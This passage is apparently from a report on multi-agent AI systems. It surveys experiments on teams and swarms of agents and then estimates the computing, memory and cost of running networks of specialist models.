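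The agents had six hours to rebuild a large existing program from scratch, without internet access. The researchers chose the five hardest of the 200 tasks in a benchmark called ProgramBench and measured the share of tests that each rebuilt program passed. They ran the largest group of agents only on pandoc, which converts documents between formats.

| Agents | Average of five programs | pandoc alone |
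|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.31% | 33.89% |
| 8 | 20.68% | not given |
| 32 | 26.52% | not given |
| 128 | 28.78% | 50.94% |
| 1,024 | not run | 55.06% |

Because the time was fixed, total computing grew with the group, so the 1,024 agents had 1,024 times the working hours of the single agent. On pandoc, each doubling of the group added an average of 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and 1.4 points after that. Pandoc accounts for more than a third of the improvement in the five-program average. The other four programs rose from about 16% to 23%. Pandoc may be easier to divide, because it handles many formats and an agent can write the code for one format without waiting for the rest.

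The results also give a rough measure of speed. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the 30-minute check. A group of 32 reached that level by the 60-minute check, and a group of 8 by the 90-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents were therefore about three times as fast, which implies a λ of 0.4. Because the researchers checked only every half hour, the true value could be quite different.

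### Ten small teams or one large one

A developer with 100 agents can have each one work alone, put them all in one team or divide them into several teams. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on 12 tasks, including speeding up code for graphics processors, writing a formal proof of a mathematical theorem, placing advertisements, designing a cantilever and exploiting a flaw in a web browser. Agents had 12 hours and could submit work to an automatic scorer as they went. Most of the experiments used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model. Team members had no assigned roles and posted their results on a shared forum.

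When 100 agents were split into ten separate teams of ten, the best team result beat the best result from 100 agents working alone on 10 of the 12 tasks. The teams' average advantage across all 12 tasks was 27%. The researchers also tried a single team of 100 on four tasks, and it lost to the ten small teams on all four, by 8% to 30%. On two of those four, it also scored below the best of 100 agents working alone.

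The best-of-N formula explains much of this. On one task, which involved classifying the nodes of a network, a single agent averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8. A team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The expected results for 100 agents are:

- best of 100 independent agents: 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7
- best of ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1

Ten teams give fewer chances of a lucky result than 100 agents working separately, but a team's average score is much higher than a single agent's. One team of 100 gives only one chance, so its expected score is its average. It can do best only if average scores keep rising with team size, but on all four tasks they fell as teams grew from 64 to 100 agents.

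Copying is a likely reason for the fall. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. This spreads a good idea quickly, but in a large team it can stop everyone from looking for a better one. The forum may also have contributed, because in teams of 64 and 100 its index showed only the newest and unread posts. Wang and colleagues ran only one to five teams of each size above ten, so the best size remains uncertain. Their formula assumes a bell curve, which many of the tasks didn't have. It predicted the winner correctly on 9 of the 12.

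The researchers also tested teams in which a manager, or orchestrator, replaced the forum. On the three tasks they report, these teams did worse than both the forum teams and independent agents. On a groundwater problem, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while forum teams averaged 76.5. Workers in the managed teams had to wait for the manager and could share discoveries only through it.

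Teams with an orchestrator sometimes do well. The company in *Avalon-M1* had a chief executive and did well, but its members could also talk to each other and had trained together. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, centralised teams did best on financial analysis, which is easy to divide up in advance. The tasks above required agents to discover what worked, so a manager couldn't know in advance what to assign. A network that relies on an orchestrator may therefore do better if its specialists can also contact each other directly.

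### Results that no single agent reached

Adding agents can help more than giving one agent more time. On the network-classification task, doubling an agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working together for 6 hours, which is the same number of agent-hours, averaged 5.4 points more than one agent did in 6 hours. A lone agent seems to settle on one approach and then spend the extra hours refining it.

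*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a group of agents can achieve more than a single agent. The researchers, from Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the player has to work out the rules by trial and error. Agents in a team posted their findings in a shared log. The researchers instructed them to start with different approaches and to adopt a teammate's only after seeing a clearly better result.

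In the game LP85, a single agent failed in all 64 trials, while teams of five succeeded in 13 of 20 (65%). A single agent's true success rate could still be as high as about 4.6%, at the 95% confidence level. But even at that rate, at least one of five independent agents would succeed only 21% of the time, so having five chances to get lucky is unlikely to explain the teams' result.

Across all 25 games, teams of five solved 8.0%, while the best of five independent agents solved 2.2%. Park and colleagues calculate that it would take 33 independent agents to match the team's average, but the results would differ by game. By their method, 33 independent agents would still never solve LP85, but would solve two other games about half the time, compared with 15% and 20% for the teams. Teams of five solved only four games at least once, and most of their advantage came from two of them.

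"No single agent" also means only that no agent working alone solved LP85 within the benchmark's limit on moves per level. Each member of a team had its own allowance, so a team of five could explore with up to five times as many moves and pool what it learned. One agent with five times the allowance might have solved LP85 too.

Teams also did better on two research problems with no limit on moves. One was packing irregular shapes into the smallest rectangle. A team of four Claude Opus 4.6 agents scored 0.922, and the best single agent scored 0.893. The other was shrinking a program that recognises handwritten digits while keeping its accuracy at 99.4% or above. Over 96 hours, a team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents got it down to 1,957 bytes. The best independent agent got it down to 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution is 2,461 bytes.

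In all three cases, the agents could measure whether an idea had improved the result. On Terminal-Bench, where partial progress is harder to judge, teams of two did no better than two independent agents. On ARC-AGI-3, teams did worse than independent agents when each agent had used fewer than about 400,000 output tokens, because much of the teams' early work went into coordination.

A physics project shows how a group can build something from parts found by different members. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for mathematical models of materials in which a fragile quantum state of electrons would be more robust. They measured robustness by the energy gap that protects the state, calculated for small groups of electrons. Up to 48 Claude Opus 5.5 agents searched for ways to widen the gap and shared their results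 on a message board.

Starting from one material, the best swarm widened the gap by a factor of at least 10.8, while six isolated agents widened it by factors of 1.1 to 3.2. Starting from another material, the swarm reached a factor of 16.3. Three of the six isolated agents found nothing that passed all the tests, and the best of the others reached 11.5. Large gains required changing the amplitude and phase of the electron waves together. Different agents in the swarm discovered useful changes of each kind, and 45% of the swarm's requests to the simulator changed both, compared with fewer than 1% of the isolated agents' requests.

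Each agent in the swarm used fewer tokens than an isolated agent, but the swarm as a whole had more agents and more computing, so the comparison doesn't show what one agent could have done with the entire budget. The record of who found what is better evidence, because it shows that several agents worked on the final design, each starting from another's result.

### The Navier–Stokes run

The largest and most famous swarm so far worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it can, after about 10,000 agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours. The agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI described as "significantly more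 capable than GPT-6 Astra", its best public model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

OpenAI reports that the agents sent 2.7 million messages and used about 130 billion output tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem. Each agent used about 13 million tokens and sent about three messages an hour. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculated that all the problems OpenAI attempted, which took 300 billion tokens, would have cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million.

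The proof does not yet have official recognition. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* treated the problem as solved, while International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* noted at the time that nobody had independently verified the proof. OpenAI spent another 17 hours translating its 165-page argument into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem posed by the Clay Mathematics Institute. NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours* explains that the institute also requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute therefore can't award the prize before September 2028, and OpenAI has said it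 won't claim the money.

Even if the proof is correct, it doesn't show that the problem needed a swarm. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said in an interview quoted by Understanding AI, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent". He gave most of the credit to the model and said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but that OpenAI hadn't tested this because such runs are expensive.

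Ord's estimates give a rough idea of how much time the extra agents may have saved. If λ was 0.6, 1,000 agents would have needed about 15 days instead of 88 hours, and used about 40% of the computing. A single agent would have needed two and a half years, or one year if λ was 0.5 and more than six if it was 0.7. These figures assume that a lone agent would keep making progress for that long. That is doubtful, because the agents in Wang and colleagues' test gained little from a second six hours. A much stronger model may be better at continuing alone, but nobody outside OpenAI can test that.

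### When many weak agents beat one strong one

All these comparisons become harder for the swarm if the total amount of computing is fixed, because each new agent leaves less for the others. In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) worked out when splitting the computing among agents helps on questions with two possible answers. They measure an agent by its bias, which is how far its accuracy is above chance. An agent that is right half the time has a bias of 0, and one that is right 55% of the time has a bias of 0.10.

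The argument for weak agents goes as follows:

1. An agent's bias grows as its computing budget raised to the power β. A low β means that extra thinking helps only a little.
2. If *N* agents share the budget equally, each one's bias is lower by a factor of *N*^β.
3. The agents vote in small groups, then the groups' answers go to another round of votes, and so on. No agent can read thousands of messages at once, so they need several rounds.
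4. If voting works, it multiplies the bias by *N*^*s* in total. The exponent *s* depends on how often the agents make the same mistakes and how much the messages lose.
5. The group therefore beats the single agent when *s* is greater than β.

Suppose one agent with the whole budget is right 55% of the time and β is 0.2. If 27 agents share the budget equally, each is right only 52.6% of the time. If they make independent mistakes and vote in groups of three, each round multiplies a small bias by about 1.5, which makes *s* 0.37. After three rounds the group is right 58.7% of the time, more often than the single agent. If β is 0.5, each agent is so much weaker that the group is right only about 53% of the time, less often than the single agent.

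Shared mistakes can also remove the advantage. If the members of each voting group share a flaw that makes them give identical answers half the time, each round multiplies the bias by 1.25 instead of 1.5. With β at 0.2, the 27 agents then do no better than the single one. Communication errors are worse, because if they change the answer in more than one message in six, each round of voting in groups of three brings the agents closer to chance.

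Liu and colleagues tested the theory only on simulated agents that fit its assumptions. The theory also describes voting, which leaves out the way agents in the games and the physics project built on each other's discoveries. Still, the theory helps explain why results differ so much. The small model in the parallel-teams experiment gained almost nothing from extra hours, so its β was low, and teams did well. Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams the same limit on thinking tokens, and the single agents usually did better.

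Dividing a task among agents can work less well than having each agent attempt the whole task, even when the divided system is allowed more turns. In *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026), models wrote programs and machine-checked proofs that the programs were correct. Either 16 agents worked independently on the whole problem, with up to 32 turns each, or up to 128 agents proved separate parts, with 8 turns each. The divided system's limit on total turns was twice as high, but independent agents did better with three of the four models. With Claude Opus 4.5, independent agents solved 74.1% of the problems and the divided system solved 66.7%. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, solving 57.7% with the work divided and 55.6% with independent agents.

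### How far the gains extend

Experiments with anywhere from a few agents to a few hundred are now part of a debate about millions of agents. Ramez Naam, a futurist and writer, argues that large groups of agents will mostly add speed and will do much less to help solve harder problems. He is replying to predictions that large numbers of AI systems could do AI research and sharply accelerate progress.

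Naam distinguishes several kinds of diminishing returns. If output grows as the number of agents to the power 0.5, doubling the output takes four times as many agents. At a power of 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and at 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. Logarithmic returns are weaker, because each tenfold increase in agents adds only a fixed amount of output. In the weakest cases, that amount shrinks with each tenfold increase. He thinks the best data on larger teams show logarithmic or weaker gains on hard problems.

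The models Ord criticises assume much larger gains from adding researchers. One, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, assumes that twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, a λ of 1. Another, by Alan Chan and colleagues, assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, equivalent to a λ of about 1.4. At that rate, 100 researchers would achieve more than 500 times as much as one, compared with 10 to 25 times as much under Ord's estimates.

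Naam and Ord disagree less than this suggests, because they measure different things. Ord's λ describes how much sooner a group finishes, while Naam is mainly concerned with how hard a problem it can solve. If the formulas held for a billion agents, a λ of 0.6 would make them 250,000 times as fast as one. The best score would rise far more slowly. The best of a billion independent attempts would be only about 6 standard deviations above the average, compared with 2.5 for the best of 100.

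Ability can still be growing when a score is flat, though. The pandoc result fits Naam's weakest category, since later doublings added fewer points than earlier ones. But the tests that still fail after 128 agents have worked on a program are probably the hardest, so a point gained there may represent more progress than an early one.

Park and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. A team of three matched 13 independent agents and a team of five matched 33, so the advantage grew faster than the team. They suggest that the gains might compound. This is weak evidence of a trend, because it covers only two team sizes and most of the effect came from two games. They also acknowledge that returns may diminish beyond five agents. Wang and colleagues' teams had started to get worse by 100 agents.

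Training could change all these numbers. Brown said that earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone and that messages from other agents disrupted them. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents. If Ord's λ describes models that are still learning to cooperate, it may be too low for later models. Brown doesn't expect swarms of agents to make AI research 100 times faster soon, but he wouldn't rule out a threefold speedup.

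### Copies and specialists

Nearly all of this evidence comes from copies of one model. In *Agensh*, the agents' instructions differed only in an identification number. The employees of the company in *Avalon-M1* had titles such as "Data Engineer" but shared all their parameters. The experiments therefore measure the benefit of having more workers, and provide little evidence about combining different bodies of knowledge.

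Some specialisation did develop. In the groups of 128 programmers, agents began to choose reviewers according to what those reviewers had worked on before. Among 1,024, several took on merging other agents' code. When one agent failed at a task, another with experience in the same area could take over. These agents specialised through what they had read and done during the six hours. A patent-law specialist couldn't take over from a chemist so easily, so a network would need spare copies of each specialist to be as well protected against failures.

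Different models should make fewer identical mistakes than copies of one model, which makes voting more effective in Liu and colleagues' theory. But voting helps only when every voter has some knowledge of the subject. A maritime insurance specialist's vote on the chemistry of a salt adds noise. Copies can also easily adopt each other's work, especially when an automatic score identifies the best version. Specialists from different fields have no common score for their work on the patent dispute.

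Swarms can nevertheless help a network find knowledge that nobody has written down. The agents that solved LP85 worked out its rules by playing, and those in the physics project discovered which changes to the electron waves worked together. Neither finding was in any training text. A specialist could fill gaps in its field the same way wherever it can test its ideas quickly and cheaply, as AlphaZero did in chess. Chemistry agents with a simulator may learn something new about salts, but this method wouldn't work for agents in patent law because they can't repeatedly test how a judge will decide.

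## How much computing such a network needs

Before there were AI agents to measure, researchers studied the brain to estimate how much computing a machine with human abilities would need. Developers can now count the arithmetic operations their models perform. For a network of 1,000 specialists, the brain-based estimate is several hundred times higher than this count. But the count leaves out memory, which is a bigger burden than arithmetic for such a network.

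### Estimates from the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement, and engineers had already written robot vision programs that do the same. His estimate has four steps:

1. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each reporting on one patch of the image, and updates them about ten times a second.
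2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to produce one such signal.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The last step is the weakest, because it assumes that every part of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina. Moravec had earlier scaled by the number of neurons instead and got 10¹³, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. The same method gives 10¹² with the neuron counts in his 1998 paper, which are 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain.

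Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue processed chess moves at a speed equivalent to 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

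Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He gave most weight to estimates of the work needed to imitate the signals between neurons, which put the requirement at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. A simple multiplication produces that range. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. On average, a signal crosses each one between once every ten seconds and once a second, and a computer might need 1 to 100 FLOP to work out the effect:

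- low end: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP per second
- high end: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

Carlsmith also looked for an upper limit in the brain's energy use. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each FLOP requires erasing at least one bit, the brain can perform at most that many FLOP per second. Carlsmith did not consider the argument conclusive. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is necessary.

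Carlsmith warned readers not to put much confidence in these numbers. Neuroscientists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, yet nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the worm in a wide range of situations. Experts' estimates also depended on their starting assumptions. Some assumed a simple model of the neuron and asked for evidence that it needed more detail, while others assumed that all the biological detail mattered until somebody showed otherwise. Carlsmith suspected that the people he interviewed leaned towards lower numbers.

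A more basic objection is that a fast computer is not enough without the right software. Carlsmith pointed out that the Fugaku supercomputer could already perform 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, more than the top of his range, but nobody knew how to make it do a person's work. Finding the right software by training takes far more computing than running it. He gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

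A fast machine may also have too little memory. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which matches Carlsmith's middle figure. But it has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding Moravec's 100 terabytes would take 1,250 of them. Carlsmith describes a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its synapses. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

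If each of 1,000 specialised systems needed as much computing as a brain, the network would need 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at Carlsmith's middle figure, and from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ across his range. These figures are probably too high, because a system that specialises in patent law doesn't have to see, walk or recognise faces.

### Training one model or many

To predict one token, a model uses each of its parameters in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens therefore takes about

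*C* = 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP.

The software developer Colin Percival argues in *Generalist AI doesn't scale* (2024) that this makes a general model wasteful. A model with *N* parameters needs a number of training examples proportional to *N*, because with fewer it memorises them instead of learning general patterns. Each example takes work proportional to *N*, so the total grows with *N*², as in Drexler's cost argument. If developers split the model into *k* experts, each with *N*/*k* parameters and *N*/*k* examples, the total becomes

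*k* × (*N*/*k*)² = *N*²/*k*.

With 100 experts, training takes a hundredth as much computing. Percival would add a router, which he calls a "dispatcher". He accepts that the experts would not combine their subjects, but expects that one expert can answer most queries.

However, Percival's experts share nothing, whereas real specialists all need the same language and general background. Suppose this common core makes up a share *c* of the original model. Each expert has to learn the core as well as its own part of the rest, so training them all costs

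*k* × (*c* + (1 − *c*)/*k*)²

times as much as training the general model. The saving disappears when *c* reaches 1/(√*k* + 1). For 100 experts that is 1/11, or about 9%, and for 1,000 experts it is only about 3%.

Developers can avoid most of the repetition by training the core once, copying it, and training each copy further in its own domain. As a fraction of the general model's computing, the core then needs *c*² and the experts need (1 − *c*) × (*c* + (1 − *c*)/*k*), because every specialist token still has to pass through the core. The total is *c* + (1 − *c*)²/*k*, which is always less than the general model needs. The table gives the computing needed for 100 experts as a percentage of the general model's.

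| Core's share of the original model | Every expert learns the core | Core trained once |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1% |
| 1% | 4% | 2% |
| 5% | 35% | 6% |
| 9.1% | 100% | 10% |
| 20% | 433% | 21% |
| 50% | 2,550% | 50% |

In 2022, Margaret Li, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues developed a version of this called Branch-Train-Merge. They trained a "seed" model on mixed text, copied it, and trained each copy on a different domain. The copies didn't exchange data during training, so developers could train them in different places and add more later. To answer a question, the system blends the predictions of the most relevant copies, or averages their parameters into a single model. A later method, Branch-Train-MiX, turns the separately trained copies into a single mixture of experts.

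A specialist might have 27 billion parameters, the size of the Qwen model in most of Wang and colleagues' experiments with teams of agents. Training it from scratch on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 2.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training 1,000 of them takes 2.4 × 10²⁷. Developers could instead train one model on the 15 trillion tokens and give each of 1,000 copies another 15 billion tokens in its own field. Training all the copies further takes as much computing as training the first model, so the total is 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a 500th of what training every specialist from scratch takes. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, would finish in two weeks instead of 19 years.

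General models can also get much of Percival's saving in computing without being split up. Training takes less computing in his scheme because each token passes through only some of the parameters, and this is also true of a mixture of experts. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about 1 trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for each token, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Training it on a given amount of text takes about a thirtieth of the arithmetic needed for a model of the same size that uses all its parameters for every token. Percival compares his scheme with a model of that second type, which developers no longer have to build.

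### Running 1,000 specialists

Inference takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. If 1,000 specialists with 27 billion parameters each write 50 tokens a second, the network needs

1,000 × 2 × 2.7 × 10¹⁰ × 50 = 2.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

Three H100 chips could do this much arithmetic, but they don't have enough memory to hold the models. At one byte per parameter, each specialist takes up 27 gigabytes and the whole network 27 terabytes. Storing it would take about 340 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and their arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

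Copies of one model avoid this because they can share a single set of parameters. A thousand agents running on the same 27-billion-parameter model need only 27 gigabytes to store its parameters, plus some memory for each agent's own work. Specialists with different parameters can't share them in this way.

Reading the parameters limits a chip even more than storing them does. A model writes one token at a time, and for every token the chip must move all the active parameters from memory to its arithmetic units. To run one specialist at 50 tokens a second, the chip must read 1.35 terabytes per second. An H100 can read at most about 3.35 terabytes per second, which is enough for two specialists, although it has room to store nearly three.

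When many users share a model, a chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them, which is called batching. Epoch AI calculated its effect for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, with requests of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. In theory, 100 users would each receive an answer in about 0.9 seconds, and 870 users in about 1.3 seconds. The rack would serve nearly nine times as many people, and each would wait about 40% longer. Above 870 users, the speed of the chips' arithmetic limits total output, so adding users no longer increases it.

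Batching doesn't remove every demand on memory, because each user needs a separate KV cache. This cache stores the model's calculations about the text so far, and the model has to read it for every new token. For Kimi K2.6, the cache takes up about 280 megabytes per 8,000 tokens of text.

Chips also run slower in practice than their rated speeds. Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 test runs of the very similar Kimi K2.5 and found that chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their rated memory speed. The memory figure includes delays while chips exchange data, which a small model running on one chip would mostly avoid.

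Developers can recover much of the lost efficiency with adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that adjust a shared model for one domain. Suppose one table of parameters in the model has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, or 25 million numbers. A common type of adapter leaves this table unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, one 5,000 by 16 and the other 16 by 5,000. Together they contain 160,000 numbers, or 0.64% as many as the original table. The width of 16 is called the adapter's rank. Users of different specialists can share the large model in one batch, and the chip reads a separate adapter for each specialist.

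The next table gives estimates of how many H100s it takes to run 1,000 agents at 50 tokens a second, if each agent has a KV cache of 280 megabytes. The lower number applies if the chips read memory at their full rated speed, and the higher one applies if they read it at 30% of that speed.

| Arrangement | Memory for parameters | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate specialists | 27 terabytes | 410–1,360 |
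| One model with 1,000 adapters of rank 64 | 720 gigabytes | 15–50 |
| One model with 1,000 adapters of rank 16 | 200 gigabytes | 8–24 |
| 1,000 copies of one model | 27 gigabytes | 5–16 |

Adapters may not hold enough knowledge for a demanding field. A rank-16 adapter for this model has about 170 million parameters. If it stored 2 bits in each, as Allen-Zhu and Li's full models did, it could hold about 350 million bits, roughly a third of the billion bits allowed for each occupation in the earlier calculation. A rank-64 adapter would have room for the full billion. But Allen-Zhu and Li measured models trained from scratch, so the rate for adapters could well be different.

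A network can also save chip memory by loading specialists only when a question needs them. If only 20 of the 1,000 specialists are in use at a time, seven chips can hold them. Copying a 27-gigabyte specialist from a server's ordinary memory to a chip takes about half a second at 50 gigabytes per second. Two half-second delays would matter little for the patent dispute, but a network that switched specialists at every step would spend much of its time loading them.

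Smaller specialists would also help. If each had 500 million parameters, as estimated earlier, the whole network would take up only 500 gigabytes, which also fits on seven chips. But that estimate covered only storing knowledge, and a model that small may not reason well enough to use it.

### What teams of agents have cost

In July 2026 Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, published the costs of a large project by teams of AI agents. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes how Cursor gave the agents the 835-page manual of SQLite, a widely used database program, and had them rebuild the program without access to the original code, its tests or the internet. Planner agents divided the work into smaller and smaller pieces, and worker agents wrote the code. Cursor then checked the result against a large set of database queries with known answers.

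With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker, the project cost $10,565. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's inexpensive programming model, Composer 2.5, as worker, it cost $1,339. Both teams eventually passed every test. Nearly all of the saving came from the workers, which cost $9,373 in the first team and $411 in the second, while the planners cost about $1,200 and $900. Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run and more than 90% in most, so their price largely determined the total.

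This gives some support to Drexler's proposal that a large general model should direct cheaper specialists. In Kim and colleagues' web-search results, however, strong workers mattered more than a strong orchestrator. The tasks may explain the difference, because a planner can turn a detailed manual into precise instructions for a cheap programmer, but can't specify a search as precisely before anyone knows where the answer is. The support is also limited because Cursor, which sells Composer, ran the comparison itself and tested only a few combinations of models.

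A more expensive planner can reduce costs or increase them. Claude Fable 5 costs about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but its planning bill was slightly lower because it used far fewer tokens. But the Composer workers under Fable used several times as many tokens as those under Opus, for reasons Lin doesn't explain, and the whole project cost substantially more.

Poor coordination can waste computing. In Cursor's older system, agents running Grok 4.5 submitted 68,000 code changes in two hours, about 70 times the rate in the new system. The run had more than 70,000 conflicts between changes before Cursor paused it. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. Its improvements included shared records of design decisions and a neutral agent to settle conflicts.

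In a rough comparison published in 2025, Anthropic reported that its single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its teams of agents about 15 times as many. At the same price per token, a team therefore costs nearly four times as much as one agent, though the ratio depends on the size of the team and the task. Cursor's figures don't allow this comparison because it did not report a single agent's token use on the same project.

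### How many agents existing chips could run

Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6. About 3.4 million of these chips existed by the end of 2025, providing roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. The estimate depends heavily on how much text each agent has to keep track of. The last column assumes that each agent writes 50 tokens a second.

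| Input per request | Output tokens per second, all chips | Agents at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 400 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 120 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 10 million |

The middle row is probably closest to agents' average use today. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a hardware test based on recordings of programming agents at work. The agents' requests averaged about 27,000 tokens of input and ranged from about 5,000 to 131,000. The test adds agents to a system until it can no longer give each one an acceptable speed. A data centre can therefore run more agents if its users accept slower service.

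*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on the personal blog 01.me, gives a lower estimate of 6.8 million agents. It assumes that the world has the equivalent of 6 million Nvidia H200 chips and uses 60% of them for inference. Each group of eight chips produces 3,000 tokens a second at its peak and half that on average, enough for 15 agents at 100 tokens a second. Much of the gap comes from the assumed speed per chip. The post's average is about 190 tokens a second, while Epoch AI's figures work out at about 1,800 for medium-length requests and 150 for the longest, so the post's speed is reasonable for agents with very long histories but probably too low for the average agent.

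Neither estimate measures how much work the agents would do. In October 2025, Epoch AI tried to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI's computing power was equivalent to, counting only tasks that AI could already do. It estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute would produce about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so GPT-5's output would equal that of 80 million people. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for each hour of human work, which would reduce the total to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Combining the two approaches gave a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

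Epoch AI also tried the brain-based method. OpenAI could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day on inference, enough for only about 100,000 workers if each brain is equivalent to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The post describes this as 500 times lower than its main estimate, although its own figures give a factor of 70. Carlsmith's full range gives anywhere from about 1,000 to 10 million workers, so a brain-based estimate is of little use for planning a data centre.

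All these totals assume that the agents are copies of one model, which can share batches. The needs of a network of separate specialists should instead be compared with the stock of chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026. The 1,000-specialist network would need at most about 1,360 H100s, or 0.01% of that. Even 50,000 specialists, one for each speciality in the larger estimate of how much people know, would need less than 0.5%. These percentages are approximate because H100-equivalents measure chips' performance rather than their memory.

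With 1,000 specialists, that much hardware serves just 1,000 conversations at a time, one per specialist. If 10 million people used the network at once and spread their questions evenly, each specialist would have 10,000 users. Its batches would then be full, and the network would need about as much hardware per answer as copies of one model would. In practice, demand would be very uneven, and a rarely used specialist would still take up its own 27 gigabytes of memory unless the network loaded it only when someone asked it a question.

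## Forecasts of when the hardware would be affordable

The world already has far more chips than the network of 1,000 specialists needs, but someone still has to pay for them. Forecasters have tried since at least the 1980s to predict when a machine with human abilities would become affordable. Much of their disagreement comes from using different definitions of "affordable".

### What counts as affordable

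Moravec's forecast was for a $1,000 computer, a price he chose as a round figure. He expected human-like machines to make economic sense only once they cost less than humans. The biggest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of his estimate of the human brain's computing power, but he saw no reason to use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available for work.

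A looser standard compares the machine's hourly cost with the wage of the person it replaces. Luke Muehlhauser discussed a much looser one in a 2016 report for Open Philanthropy, under which the machine could cost up to 10,000 times as much as a human worker. It would have to match the median worker in 95% of occupations after at most six months of training. He suggested that forecasters interested in jobs should use human cost as the limit instead, and that those worried about losing control of AI might ignore cost altogether.

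If price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, doubles every *T* years, then meeting a standard that is *r* times stricter takes

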